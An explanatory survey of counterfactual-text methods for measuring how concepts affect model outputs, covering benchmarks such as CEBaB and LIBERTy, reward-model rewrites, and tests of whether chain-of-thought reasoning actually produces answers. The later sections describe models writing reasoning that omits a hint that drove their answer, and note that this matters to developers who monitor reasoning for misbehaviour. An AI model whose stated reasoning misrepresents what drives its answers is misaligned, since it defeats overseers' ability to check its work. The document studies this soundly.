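An analyst can test whether a concept affects a model's answer by comparing its answers to two texts that differ only in that concept. This is easy for a single word such as "festival", which a program can insert or delete without changing anything else. Changing an applicant's gender or removing a patient's headache from the text usually means rewriting several sentences, which changes other things too, so most of the work goes into producing a second text that isolates the concept.

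### The causal concept effect

The usual measure is the causal concept effect (CaCE), which *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) introduced for image classifiers. Let f(X) be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers for a text X, and let the concept C change from c to c′:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

This is the average treatment effect with the concept as the cause and the model's output as the outcome. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, use a version for a single text x, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE):

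ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), noise = ε] − f(x)

Here ε stands for the noise terms behind x, such as the other events of the reviewer's dinner. If these terms completely determine the new text x′, the formula reduces to f(x′) − f(x).

One of Abraham and colleagues' toy reviews reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Changing the food from good to bad gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a classifier gives the original a 0.80 probability of being positive and the new version 0.35. The ICaCE is then −0.45 for "positive" and +0.45 for "negative". Both measures have one number for each possible answer.

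In practice the analysis has five steps.

1. Choose a concept and the two values to compare.
2. Decide what else may change. For a total effect, the concept's mediators change along with it. For a direct effect, they stay as they were. Confounders stay the same in both cases.
3. Write the counterfactual text. Have a person or a different model check that the concept changed and that nothing else did, apart from any permitted mediators.
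4. Run the model on both texts with the same instructions and settings, and subtract one set of answer probabilities from the other.
5. Average over many texts. Look at the spread as well as the mean, because effects in opposite directions cancel out.

Analysts can edit a model's written reasoning in much the same way.

### Edits by people, edits by models and matched texts

CEBaB is a collection of restaurant reviews for measuring how changing one concept in a text affects a model's answer. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 real reviews from the website OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them so that the food, service, ambiance or noise became good, became bad or went unmentioned, while the rest of the experience stayed the same. This produced a dataset of 15,089 texts. Five people then judged each aspect of every text, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. For 99%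 of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. The edits were often large, because removing a complaint about the food can mean rewriting most of a short review.

The star ratings show how much each aspect matters to human readers, and the same pairs of texts can be used to measure how much it matters to a model. Abraham and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict the stars. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's by 1.90. The human and BERT figures were 0.72 and 0.75 for noise, 0.98 and 1.42 for service, and 0.93 and 1.27 for ambiance. Abraham and colleagues take the results as a sign that BERT has captured the real effects, but its effects for service and ambiance were more than a third larger than the human ones.

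The averages also depend on which texts people edited. Going from bad food to no mention of food raised the human ratings by 1.37 stars, and going from no mention to good food raised them by 1.02. These two steps add up to 2.39 stars, but going straight from bad to good raised the ratings by 1.84. The totals would have to match within any one set of reviews, but they differ here because the three averages come from different sets.

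Few analysts can pay for thousands of human edits. Abraham and colleagues therefore used CEBaB to test methods that estimate an effect without an edited text, for example by locating the concept in the network's activations. Most of these methods did worse than a simple baseline called matching, which looks for another real review with the aspects that the edited one should have and compares the model's outputs for that review and the original.

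A matched text differs from the original in many other ways, and matching works only if those differences average out. In the invented festival reviews, random matches would reproduce the inflated estimate of 0.38, and only matches from the same source would give the true 0.20. An analyst who doesn't know about the sources can't make those matches.

The remaining option is to have a language model do the editing. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) describes prompts that instruct a model to change one concept and keep the confounding concepts unchanged. On CEBaB, this worked better than matching. Because each explanation requires running a large model, the paper also describes a method that needs less computation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one to find good matches.

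### Counterfactual texts from a known causal model

CEBaB derives the reference effect of a concept from a human's edit of the text. Toker and colleagues wanted reference effects that come from an SCM, so they wrote three SCMs and had GPT-4o turn the values of the variables into texts. The resulting benchmark, LIBERTy, has three datasets.

- **Workplace violence.** The text is an interview with a nurse. Gender, race and age influence the nurse's licence, department and seniority, and all of these influence the risk of violence. Toker and colleagues adapted the graph from a study of nurses in Minnesota.
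- **Disease detection.** The text is a patient's post on a medical forum. The disease (migraine, sinusitis or influenza) causes the symptoms. Light sensitivity and nasal congestion also affect headache.
- **CV screening.** The text is an applicant's personal statement. Gender, race and age influence education, which influences work experience, certificates, volunteering and the final quality label.

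The equations are simple. In CV screening, for example, two of them are:

- Education ← 0.4 × (Race + Age + Gender) + noise, rounded and kept between 0 and 3
- Quality ← 0.3 × (Education + Volunteering + Certificates + Experience) + noise, rounded and kept between 0 and 2

The variables are numerical codes. Race, for instance, runs from 0 to 3. Toker and colleagues took some of the patterns from US labour statistics, but they don't claim that the equations describe real applicants.

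To produce a text, a program draws the noise terms, computes the concept values, and gives GPT-4o these values, a persona and a template. The persona supplies details such as a hobby or a family anecdote. The template supplies a structure, which for CVs and forum posts comes from real texts. Decoding is deterministic, meaning GPT-4o always writes its most probable next token, so the same inputs produce the same text. Without personas and templates, all applicants with the same concept values would get the same generic statement.

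To create a counterfactual, the program keeps the noise terms, persona and template, changes one concept, recomputes the concepts downstream of it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. The abduction step is trivial because the program has recorded all the noise. The three datasets contain 3,247 pairs of texts, and most texts are around 300 words long. Human annotators found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts they checked, but only 84.7% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect the figure for CVs is lower because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive details more heavily.

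They then tested how well different methods could estimate the effects of such changes on five models. DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 were trained on the synthetic texts, while Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o were given only instructions. They scored each method separately on the size and the order of the effects it estimated.

The error distance compares the estimated ICaCE with the one from the SCM's counterfactual. It is the mean of three distances, which measure the difference in direction, the difference in size, and both together. A perfect method scores 0.

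Order-faithfulness is the share of answers for which a method correctly ranks the effects of two possible changes to the same text, so a perfect method scores 1. Suppose more education would raise the probability of "recommended" by 0.30 and more work experience would raise it by 0.10. A method that estimated 0.06 and 0.02 would rank the two effects correctly, even though both estimates were far too small.

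| Method | Error, all models | Error, DeBERTa | Error, GPT-4o | Order-faithfulness, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Matching on exact predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
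| Edits by Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, so a program can search for texts with similar lists. The winning method used an encoder that Toker and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict the same label as the models under study. The method selected the three most similar texts that had the new value of the concept.

Part of the fine-tuned encoder's lead comes from the choice of models. It was itself a DeBERTa model trained for the same task, which helps explain why it was best at finding texts that another DeBERTa model would treat alike. For GPT-4o, its advantage over editing shrank from 0.34 to 0.10. On the CVs, editing had a lower error for GPT-4o than matching with the fine-tuned encoder (0.43 against 0.50), although its order-faithfulness was slightly worse. At ranking concepts by their average effect on GPT-4o's answers, editing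 tied with the fine-tuned encoder on the nurse interviews and beat it on the CVs, but did much worse on the disease posts.

### Why editing lost its lead

Toker and colleagues explain the reversal by how each benchmark defines the right answer. In CEBaB, a person edits a short review, and a language model given the same task produces something similar. In LIBERTy, changing education also changes work experience and certificates, by amounts that depend on the equations. The prompt for Gemini identified which concepts were mediators and might need adjusting, but didn't specify by how much. Matched texts came from the same SCM as the references, so the relationships between their concepts already followed its equations.

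This can't be the whole explanation, because editing did worst on disease detection (an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36), where most symptoms have no mediators. The wording of the references may account for some of the difference. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual text from scratch and may rephrase sentences unrelated to the concept. In one published pair, the change was to remove a patient's slight weakness, but the new post also drops a remark about bright light making it hard to focus in meetings. Such changes count as part of the effect in LIBERTy because GPT-4o's writing is one of the SCM's equations, but a careful editor would avoid them.

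The choice of prompt made less difference. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CVs and report that the one naming mediators and confounders did best, but in their results table, a prompt that listed all the concepts had a slightly lower error (0.54 against 0.57). Both prompts did much worse than the matching method that used the fine-tuned encoder.

If a person changes only the food in a review, the difference in the classifier's output is a real effect of that edit on the classifier. Toker and colleagues' conclusion that tests against human-written counterfactuals measure how well a model imitates human editing, and not causal effects, therefore seems too strong. The human editor holds everything else fixed, while LIBERTy's counterfactuals also include the consequences of the change. An analyst needs LIBERTy's kind to find out what would happen if applicants had more education,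 but the editor's kind to find out whether a model reacts to the mention of an applicant's race.

### Why a total effect can't show that a dependence is spurious

In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues measured each model's sensitivity to a concept in CV screening by adding up the absolute changes in its answer probabilities and averaging over texts and concept changes. The score ranges from 0, when no probability changes, to 2. They compared this score with the concept's effect on the true quality label in the SCM.

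| Concept changed | Effect in the SCM | Effect on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.636 | 0.417 |
| Gender | 0.369 | 0.208 |
| Age | 0.913 | 0.355 |
| Education | 1.357 | 0.679 |
| Work experience | 0.866 | 0.727 |
| Certificates | 0.599 | 0.227 |

GPT-4o's score of 0.417 for race does not by itself show discrimination. In the SCM, race affects quality only through education and what follows from it. Raising the race code from 0 to 3 adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 levels of education before rounding, so the new text describes an applicant with different qualifications. A model that based its answers only on the qualifications would still have a score above zero, and it could have the same score as a model that based its answers only on the stated race.

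The gap between 0.636 and 0.417 is not evidence of fairness either. Toker and colleagues suggest that the general models' low sensitivity to demographic concepts comes from training meant to reduce bias. But GPT-4o is also only half as sensitive to education as the SCM, and less than half as sensitive to certificates, which no developer would try to suppress. Since race acts through education in these texts, a weak response to education would be enough to lower the score for race. GPT-4o had also never seen the SCM's labels, so there was no reason to expect its judgments to match them. It was even instructed to consider demographic information along with professional details.

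To separate these possibilities, the analyst has to change the stated race while keeping education, experience and the other qualifications the same. Race has no direct effect on quality in this SCM, so any change in the model's answer would be a spurious dependence on race. The analyst could then keep the stated race and give the applicant the qualifications that would have come with a different one. Age, where the figures are 0.913 and 0.355, would need the same two tests.

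### Numbers and wording in maths problems

In some tasks the rules determine a mediator's value, so an analyst can hold it fixed without editing anything else. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) did this with word problems in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*. In one example, Mark has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more, and the question is how many he will have.

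The problem has three parts: the numbers, the operation (addition), and wording that doesn't affect the operation. The numbers and the operation determine the correct answer, 25. The numbers should affect the model's answer only by changing the correct answer, so Stolfo and colleagues treat any direct path from the numbers to the model's answer as unwanted. Any influence of the irrelevant wording is also unwanted.

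- **Numbers, total effect.** Replace 12 and 13 with, say, 30 and 40. The correct answer is now 70, and the model's answer should change.
- **Numbers, direct effect.** Replace 12 and 13 with 10 and 15. The correct answer is still 25, and the model's answer should not change.
- **Wording, direct effect.** Keep the numbers and substitute another story that calls for addition. The answer should not change.
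- **Whole text, total effect.** Keep the numbers and substitute a story that calls for a different operation. The answer should change.

The list omits the effect of the operation alone because turning an addition problem into a multiplication problem requires changing some of the words. Stolfo and colleagues could only get a rough idea of this effect by comparing the last two effects on the list.

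The study tested thirteen models from GPT-2 to GPT-3, using problems whose numbers and answers were at most 300. The simplest measure was how often the model's most probable answer changed. Most of the models without instruction training changed their answers almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. By this measure, the direct effect of the numbers is how often the model's answer changes when the numbers change but the correct answer does not. For the best GPT-3 model, Davinci-003, it was 0.17 on problems with two numbers and 0.87 on problems with three.

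A direct effect of 0.87 could mean that a model relies heavily on particular numbers, or that it can't do the arithmetic, since a model that guesses among hundreds of possible answers will rarely give the same one twice. The direct effect is therefore informative only alongside the total effect and the model's accuracy. How the two effects compare also depends on the measure. When Stolfo and colleagues measured relative changes in the probability of the correct answer for the model GPT-NeoX, the total effect of the numbers was about 1,000 times the direct effect. By the simpler measure, the two were nearly equal. The model had learned to shift some probability towards the correct answer, but rarely enough to make it the most probable one.

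These results describe the models of their time, but later work kept the design. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, apply a similar distinction to logic and common-sense questions as well. They call the meaning that determines the answer the deep structure and the wording of the question the surface structure. The main problem is now that almost any change to the meaning also changes the wording, a difficulty Stolfo and colleagues had already met with the operations. Isolating the effect of meaning exactly would require giving the model the altered wording with the original meaning, and no such text exists.

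Han and colleagues use an approximation. They start with questions that the model answers correctly, such as "What is 50 times 20?", and make two edits to each. One hides the number 50, which changes both meaning and wording. The other hides the nearby word "is", which changes only the wording. They then compute

approximate direct effect = (share of answers that change after the first edit) − (share that change after the second)

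If hiding the number changed 90% of the answers and hiding the neighbouring word changed 20%, the result would be 0.70. For questions without such obvious key words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one rephrased version with a different meaning and one with the same meaning.

The study covered twelve models and five tasks. The approximate direct effect was positive for most models and rose with accuracy, and it was zero for a network with random weights. The GPT and Claude models depended more on meaning than on wording. The Llama models were more sensitive to wording, but less so as they got larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models tested, also wrote and checked the edits for two of the five tasks, which may have favoured it.

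A positive score is evidence that the answer depends more on the key words than on the words next to them. Han and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing it as comprehension of the deep structure. But a program that had memorised the multiplication table as a list of questions and answers would also stop answering "1000" once the 50 was gone.

Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 on online comments in which mentions of an identity group correlate with the label "toxic", using training sets with increasingly strong correlations. As the correlation strengthened, accuracy stayed high on comments that fit it, even though the approximate direct effect of meaning fell. On comments that went against the correlation, the two measures followed similar trends. Measuring only accuracy on a test set where every comment fits the correlation would therefore have missed the fall in the effect of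 meaning.

### When an edit changes more than it should

Language models make several kinds of mistakes when they edit texts. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 produce counterfactual texts to train smaller models, and found that it edited well only where it could do the task itself. It judged sentiment with about 93% accuracy, and its sentiment edits helped the smaller models most. It was poor at identifying how two things in a sentence are related, and on the hardest dataset of this kind its edits made the smaller models worse. In one example, it sensibly changed a flight departing from an airport into a flight arriving at one, but then labelled the relation the wrong way round. In others, the new relation held between things other than the two in question. GPT-3.5 also introduced some relations more often than others, so the edited texts were unbalanced.

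A more common problem is that the model makes the right change but also tidies up the text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with reward models, which score responses so that developers can train language models to produce better ones. When they asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a response and nothing else, it nearly always corrected the typos too. If typos lower the reward, comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of better spelling.

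Their solution is to rewrite twice. Let R be the reward, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of response y that have and lack the attribute. For a response that has the attribute, the usual estimate of its effect is R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)). Reber and colleagues replace the original with a second rewrite that restores the attribute:

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a response that lacks the attribute, the corresponding formula is

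δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average of δ over all responses is the estimated ATE. GPT-4o has now processed both texts in each comparison, so both have clean spelling.

In a test with a known answer, the researchers measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should have no effect on the reward. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews began with "It" and had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also fixed the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review start with "It" again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as typos became more frequent, while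 the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, Reber and colleagues measured the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier. They selected the reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The estimate from simply comparing long and short reviews changed with this correlation. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but gradually fell, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

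On existing reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. NCSOFT had built one of these models to reduce several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for long responses. According to the double-rewrite estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

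Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions, one of which is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo correction satisfies this assumption because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions. But if GPT-4o lengthens responses when making them more helpful and shortens them when making them less helpful, the two rewrites will differ in length, and the estimate will include the effect of length. Whether that is an error depends on what the analyst means by helpfulness. The instruction to the rewriter in effect defines the concept, so the analyst should report it with the result.

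The other assumption is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the reward whatever the value of the attribute. Suppose politeness raises the reward for a well-spelled response but not for one full of typos. The double rewrite would measure the effect of politeness only in well-spelled responses, and would overstate it for the responses people wrote. To check whether an editor introduces unwanted changes, an analyst can compare the scores of the original texts with those of the texts rewritten twice. If the editor changed only the attribute and then changed it back, the two sets of scores should look the same.

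## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer. An analyst can edit this text as easily as a prompt and see whether the answer changes. The result matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to check a model's work, including developers who monitor it for misbehaviour. If the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, correcting a mistake in the reasoning won't correct the answer.

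Reasoning can produce an answer without being a faithful explanation of it. For example, a hint in the prompt might lead a model to write a one-sided argument that never mentions the hint, and then to give the answer the argument supports. The argument produced the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn about the hint from it. Reasoning can also be faithful without producing the answer. A model might reject an applicant because of her age no matter what it wrote beforehand, and still write that her age was the reason. Editing the reasoning therefore shows whether it affects the answer, but to find out whether it is faithful, the analyst mostly has to edit the prompt.

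### Changing the reasoning and the instruction separately

Two studies from 2023 introduced the main interventions. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted cues such as a suggested answer in the prompt. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into the reasoning or reworded it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, combined the two approaches to work out a causal graph for each pair of a model and a task. The graph has three variables:

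- Z, the instruction: the task description and everything else in the prompt apart from the question
- X, the reasoning
- Y, the answer, which is right or wrong

The question stays the same throughout. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model on a few hundred questions with known answers and save its reasoning.
2. Keep the instruction and change the reasoning. In maths problems, Bao and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones. In logic problems, they negated the last third of the statements. Where a dataset came with correct reasoning, they also tried substituting that.
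3. Put the original reasoning back and change the instruction, either by rewording it or by adding a sentence that suggests a wrong answer.
4. For each change, use McNemar's test to check whether accuracy differs significantly from before (p < 0.01). If it does, draw an arrow to the answer.
5. Read off the structure from the table below.

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the result changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven when both directions are equally likely.

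| Structure | Does the reasoning affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect it directly? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The reasoning explains an answer the model already favours |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| Isolation | No | No | The answer comes straight from the question, or from chance |

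The third step measures a direct effect, as defined earlier, because it keeps the reasoning as it was without the change. A hint can also affect the answer by changing what the model writes, but the procedure doesn't measure that effect.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the procedure to reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of exploratory "thinking" before the visible reasoning. The thinking becomes a fourth variable, T. They used only changes that should do harm, and expressed each effect as a share of the largest possible fall in accuracy:

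relative ATE = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If accuracy rises, they count the effect as zero.

### A chain and a common cause

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 multiplied three-digit numbers in 500 problems, with these results:

| Change | Accuracy | Net loss of right answers | Relative ATE | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | | | |
| Thinking corrupted | 0.988 | 1 | 0.2% | No |
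| Visible reasoning corrupted | 0.652 | 169 | 34.1% | Yes |
| Wrong answer suggested | 0.982 | 4 | 0.8% | No |

Only the visible reasoning gets an arrow to the answer, so the structure is a chain. Yet R1 answered almost two thirds of the problems correctly with corrupted visible reasoning. Its thinking was intact in those runs and probably contained the right product, so R1 could have taken the answer from there. When the thinking was corrupted, R1 could have taken the answer from the visible reasoning instead. Fu and colleagues changed only one at a time, so the missing arrow from the thinking doesn't mean that the thinking was useless. The thinking may also have shaped the visible reasoning, but the test removes that effect by holding the visible reasoning fixed.

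Bao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to add six-digit numbers. It was right 78.2% of the time with its own reasoning, 76.4% when they corrupted that reasoning, and 76.8% when they replaced it with correct reasoning. Neither drop was significant. But accuracy fell to 53.2% when they reworded the instruction and to 22.8% when they suggested a wrong answer. The reasoning had no detectable effect on the answer and the instruction had a large one, so this is a common-cause structure, in which the instruction influences both the reasoning and the answer.

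Other results fit that reading. In 64.8% of the additions, GPT-3.5 wrote incorrect steps and then gave the correct sum. Its accuracy was 96.2% when it was told to answer directly and 67.4% when it wrote its steps first. It could evidently add the numbers without the written steps.

### What a missing arrow means

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that there is no effect. Fu and colleagues drew no causal arrow when corrupting GPT-4's reasoning on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, made it lose 7.1% of its right answers. Yet they drew one when suggesting wrong answers to DeepSeek-R1 on addition made it lose 1.8%.

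The addition set has 500 questions, so 1.8% is a net loss of nine right answers. FOLIO has 204, and 7.1% is a net loss of ten. If nine answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the p-value is 0.004. A net loss of ten misses the 0.01 threshold only if at least two answers changed from wrong to right, as in a split of 12 to 2 (p = 0.013). With 500 questions, the same proportions would have given a split of about 29 to 5 and a p-value below 0.001. To claim that an arrow is missing, an analyst should decide beforehand what size of effect is negligible, and then show that the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

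The classification also depends on which interventions are used. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Bao and colleagues classified GPT-4 as a chain, while Fu and colleagues classified it as an isolation. In both papers, corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, which wasn't significant. But Bao and colleagues also gave GPT-4 correct reasoning, which raised its accuracy significantly, from 94.8% to 100%, so they drew an arrow from the reasoning to the answer. Fu and colleagues dropped this test and drew no arrow.

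The first paper seems right about this case, because an arrow from reasoning to answer requires only that some change in the reasoning would change the answer, and the correct reasoning fixed every remaining mistake. The corrupted numbers may have had little effect because GPT-4 detected them or did not use them.

The two papers share 24 model-task pairs, and seven of them, including GPT-4 on GSM8K, have a different structure in the second paper. All seven changes follow from dropping the tests with correct reasoning. For example, GPT-4 on the logic dataset ProofWriter went from a full connection to a chain, because suggesting a wrong answer had a significant effect only when the reasoning was correct. For Llama-2-70B, the structure changed on four of the six tasks.

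The graph also has no variable for the question. Bao and colleagues describe a chain as a structure in which the reasoning entirely determines the answer, but their procedure never changes the question while holding the reasoning fixed. A model could still be classified as a chain if it derived half its answers directly from the question rather than from its reasoning.

An arrow from the reasoning to the answer in a causal graph doesn't show how the model used the reasoning. Corrupting the numbers in GPT-4's written multiplications cut its accuracy from 85.8% to 4.0%, but GPT-4 may have either added up the corrupted intermediate results or copied a corrupted total.

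### How training changes the structure

Fu and colleagues classified five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six tasks each, which gives 30 pairs of each type.

| Models | Chain | Common cause | Full connection | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Reasoning | 63% | 3% | 30% | 3% |

Much of the difference comes from which models they compared. Four of the ordinary models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2, together had six chains in 24 model-task pairs. The newer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had three chains in six tasks, as did each of the three reasoning models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (a method called distillation). Only R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, did better, with five each. Developers had trained both with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for solving problems with checkable answers. Fu and colleagues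 conclude that this training matters more than whether a model produces a separate stretch of thinking.

They also compared models before and after particular kinds of training, and GPT-3.5 with and without worked examples in its prompt.

| Model | Mean relative effect of the reasoning | Mean relative effect of the instruction | Chains out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 40.3% | 16.2% | 2 |
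| GPT-3.5, two examples | 50.0% | 9.2% | 3 |
| Mistral-7B, base model | 39.9% | 36.9% | 3 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on sample responses | 32.4% | 39.4% | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, then trained on human preferences | 30.1% | 19.7% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 61.2% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 58.7% | 5.5% | 4 |

Examples in the prompt helped a little. For Mistral-7B, training on sample responses seems to have weakened the link from reasoning to answer and strengthened the link from instruction to answer. Preference training then appears to have halved the effect of the instruction, but this result depends on a few answers. The base model got one of the 500 additions right and got it wrong after the instruction changed, which counts as a relative effect of 100%. The preference-trained model got none right, which counts as 0%. The apparent improvement almost disappears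 when addition is left out, because the mean effect of the instruction is then 24% for the base model, 27% after training on sample responses and 24% after preference training.

Distillation raised accuracy without changing the number of chains. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 84% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model, was right 76% of the time. Both had three chains.

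Reinforcement learning gave the best result, taking Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from one chain to four. The training problems were all mathematical, but the model ended up with chains on all three logic tasks, up from one. The averages changed much less than the number of chains. The effect of the reasoning fell slightly, and most of the new chains appeared because the instruction's effect dropped below the threshold. On the reading-comprehension task LogiQA, for instance, the instruction's effect fell from 3.1% to 1.9%. On addition it rose from 7.2% to 20.4%, but this didn't change the number of chains because addition was a full connection both before and after training.

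To see whether more chains meant less reliance on spurious features, Fu and colleagues built a dataset called Math500-Noop. They took 500 competition problems and had GPT-4.1-mini add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each. A question about a function f, for example, also states that a = 7 and b = −5, although neither letter appears in the function. Competition problems rarely contain numbers that the solver doesn't need, so a habit of using every number would do well on the originals and badly on these. The measure of spurious reliance is the relative fall in accuracy:

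Δ = (accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the altered problems) / accuracy on the originals

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Δ fell from 39% to about 17% during reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained the model's base version on one set of problems, once with distillation and once with reinforcement learning. Distillation gave higher accuracy on the original problems, while reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy on the altered ones. This is good evidence that a model can have high accuracy and still depend on irrelevant conditions.

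The evidence linking it to the causal structures is weaker. Across checkpoints of two training runs, the change in the number of chains had a correlation of −0.68 with the change in Δ (p = 0.065). That p-value corresponds to eight checkpoints, four from each run. Two are starting points, where both changes are zero by definition, and the rest are successive stages of the same two runs. In one run, the number of chains went from zero to one, back to zero and then to two, so a few results close to the significance threshold could have produced much of the pattern.

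### Where to put the mistake

Bao and colleagues tried several ways of corrupting the reasoning. Negating the first or middle third of the statements had little effect, so they negated the last third. Swapping names or shuffling the steps usually made the model ignore the text and start again. It was sensible to look for a corruption that the model would treat as its own reasoning, but this means they chose the intervention partly because it had an effect, and they might have found fewer arrows with a different one.

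In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), Bentham and colleagues had raised a related objection to Lanham and colleagues' measure of faithfulness. They found that small changes made the measure vary greatly.

In newer models, which write much longer reasoning, the answer is often fixed well before the reasoning ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models, including a version of Gemma 4, on maths, logic and science questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. The model's confidence in its answer usually jumped at one sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest. Gemma often reached this point after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Much of the remaining text consisted of doubts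 and checks that did not change the answer.

The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Numbers changed | Up to the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

An analyst who corrupts only the end of a long chain of thought could therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning has no effect. Scalena and colleagues say the later steps have little to no influence, which seems too strong, since changing half of the numbers in those steps altered 28% of the answers. The two columns also come from different set-ups. The researchers kept the earlier steps intact when they corrupted the later ones, but removed the later steps when they corrupted the earlier ones. They also studied only cases in which the reasoning had greatly raised the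 model's confidence. This excludes questions that a model can answer immediately, where the reasoning is least likely to affect the answer.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) takes a more recent approach to the same problem. It distinguishes two possible causal structures for a single step. Either the computation behind the step shapes the later reasoning and the answer, or the model writes the step but what follows depends mainly on information it already had. Interventional step credit tells these apart by altering the model's parameters and measuring how much the model's confidence in the answer changes, so it doesn't have to put a visible mistake into the text.

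### Edits with a predicted result

A fall in accuracy may only mean that the corrupted text disrupted the model's processing. A more informative test is to edit the reasoning so that it implies a particular new answer, then check whether the model gives that answer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether written reasoning produces the answer by using chains of facts about invented names. The model Qwen3-4B had to look up between two and six facts in a row and write down each result. The researchers replaced the name in one step with another name, and the prompt also contained the facts needed to continue from that name. In 88.2% of cases, the model gave the answer that followed from the new name.

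They then left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations at that step with activations from a run in which it had written the other name. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. In a matched comparison, 111 cases switched to the predicted answer only after the text edit, and 14 only after the change to the activations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much a model relies on its reasoning.

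Part of the gap may come from the activation replacement method. Replacing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt should always have changed the answer, but the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. The text edit also stays in the model's context for the rest of the answer, while the replacement affects one layer of the network at one place. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps, especially in long problems. Replacing its activations gave the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases with two lookups and 29.7% with six.

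*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic tasks in which a fixed rule turns a model's notes into the answer. To grade a chemistry exam, for example, the model marks each criterion as true or false, and the grade is the sum of the points for the true ones. If the researchers flip one of these marks, only one new grade is correct. The other tasks are checking a claim by answering yes-or-no questions, checking a statement about a table by writing a database query, and predicting a short program's output by tracking its variables.

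The researchers tested 12 open-weight models, switching off the built-in reasoning mode in those that had one. They checked whether each answer followed from the model's own notes, and then whether the new answer followed from the edited notes. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases that passed both checks averaged about 20 percentage points below the share that passed the first. They interpret this drop as a sign that models often ignore edits.

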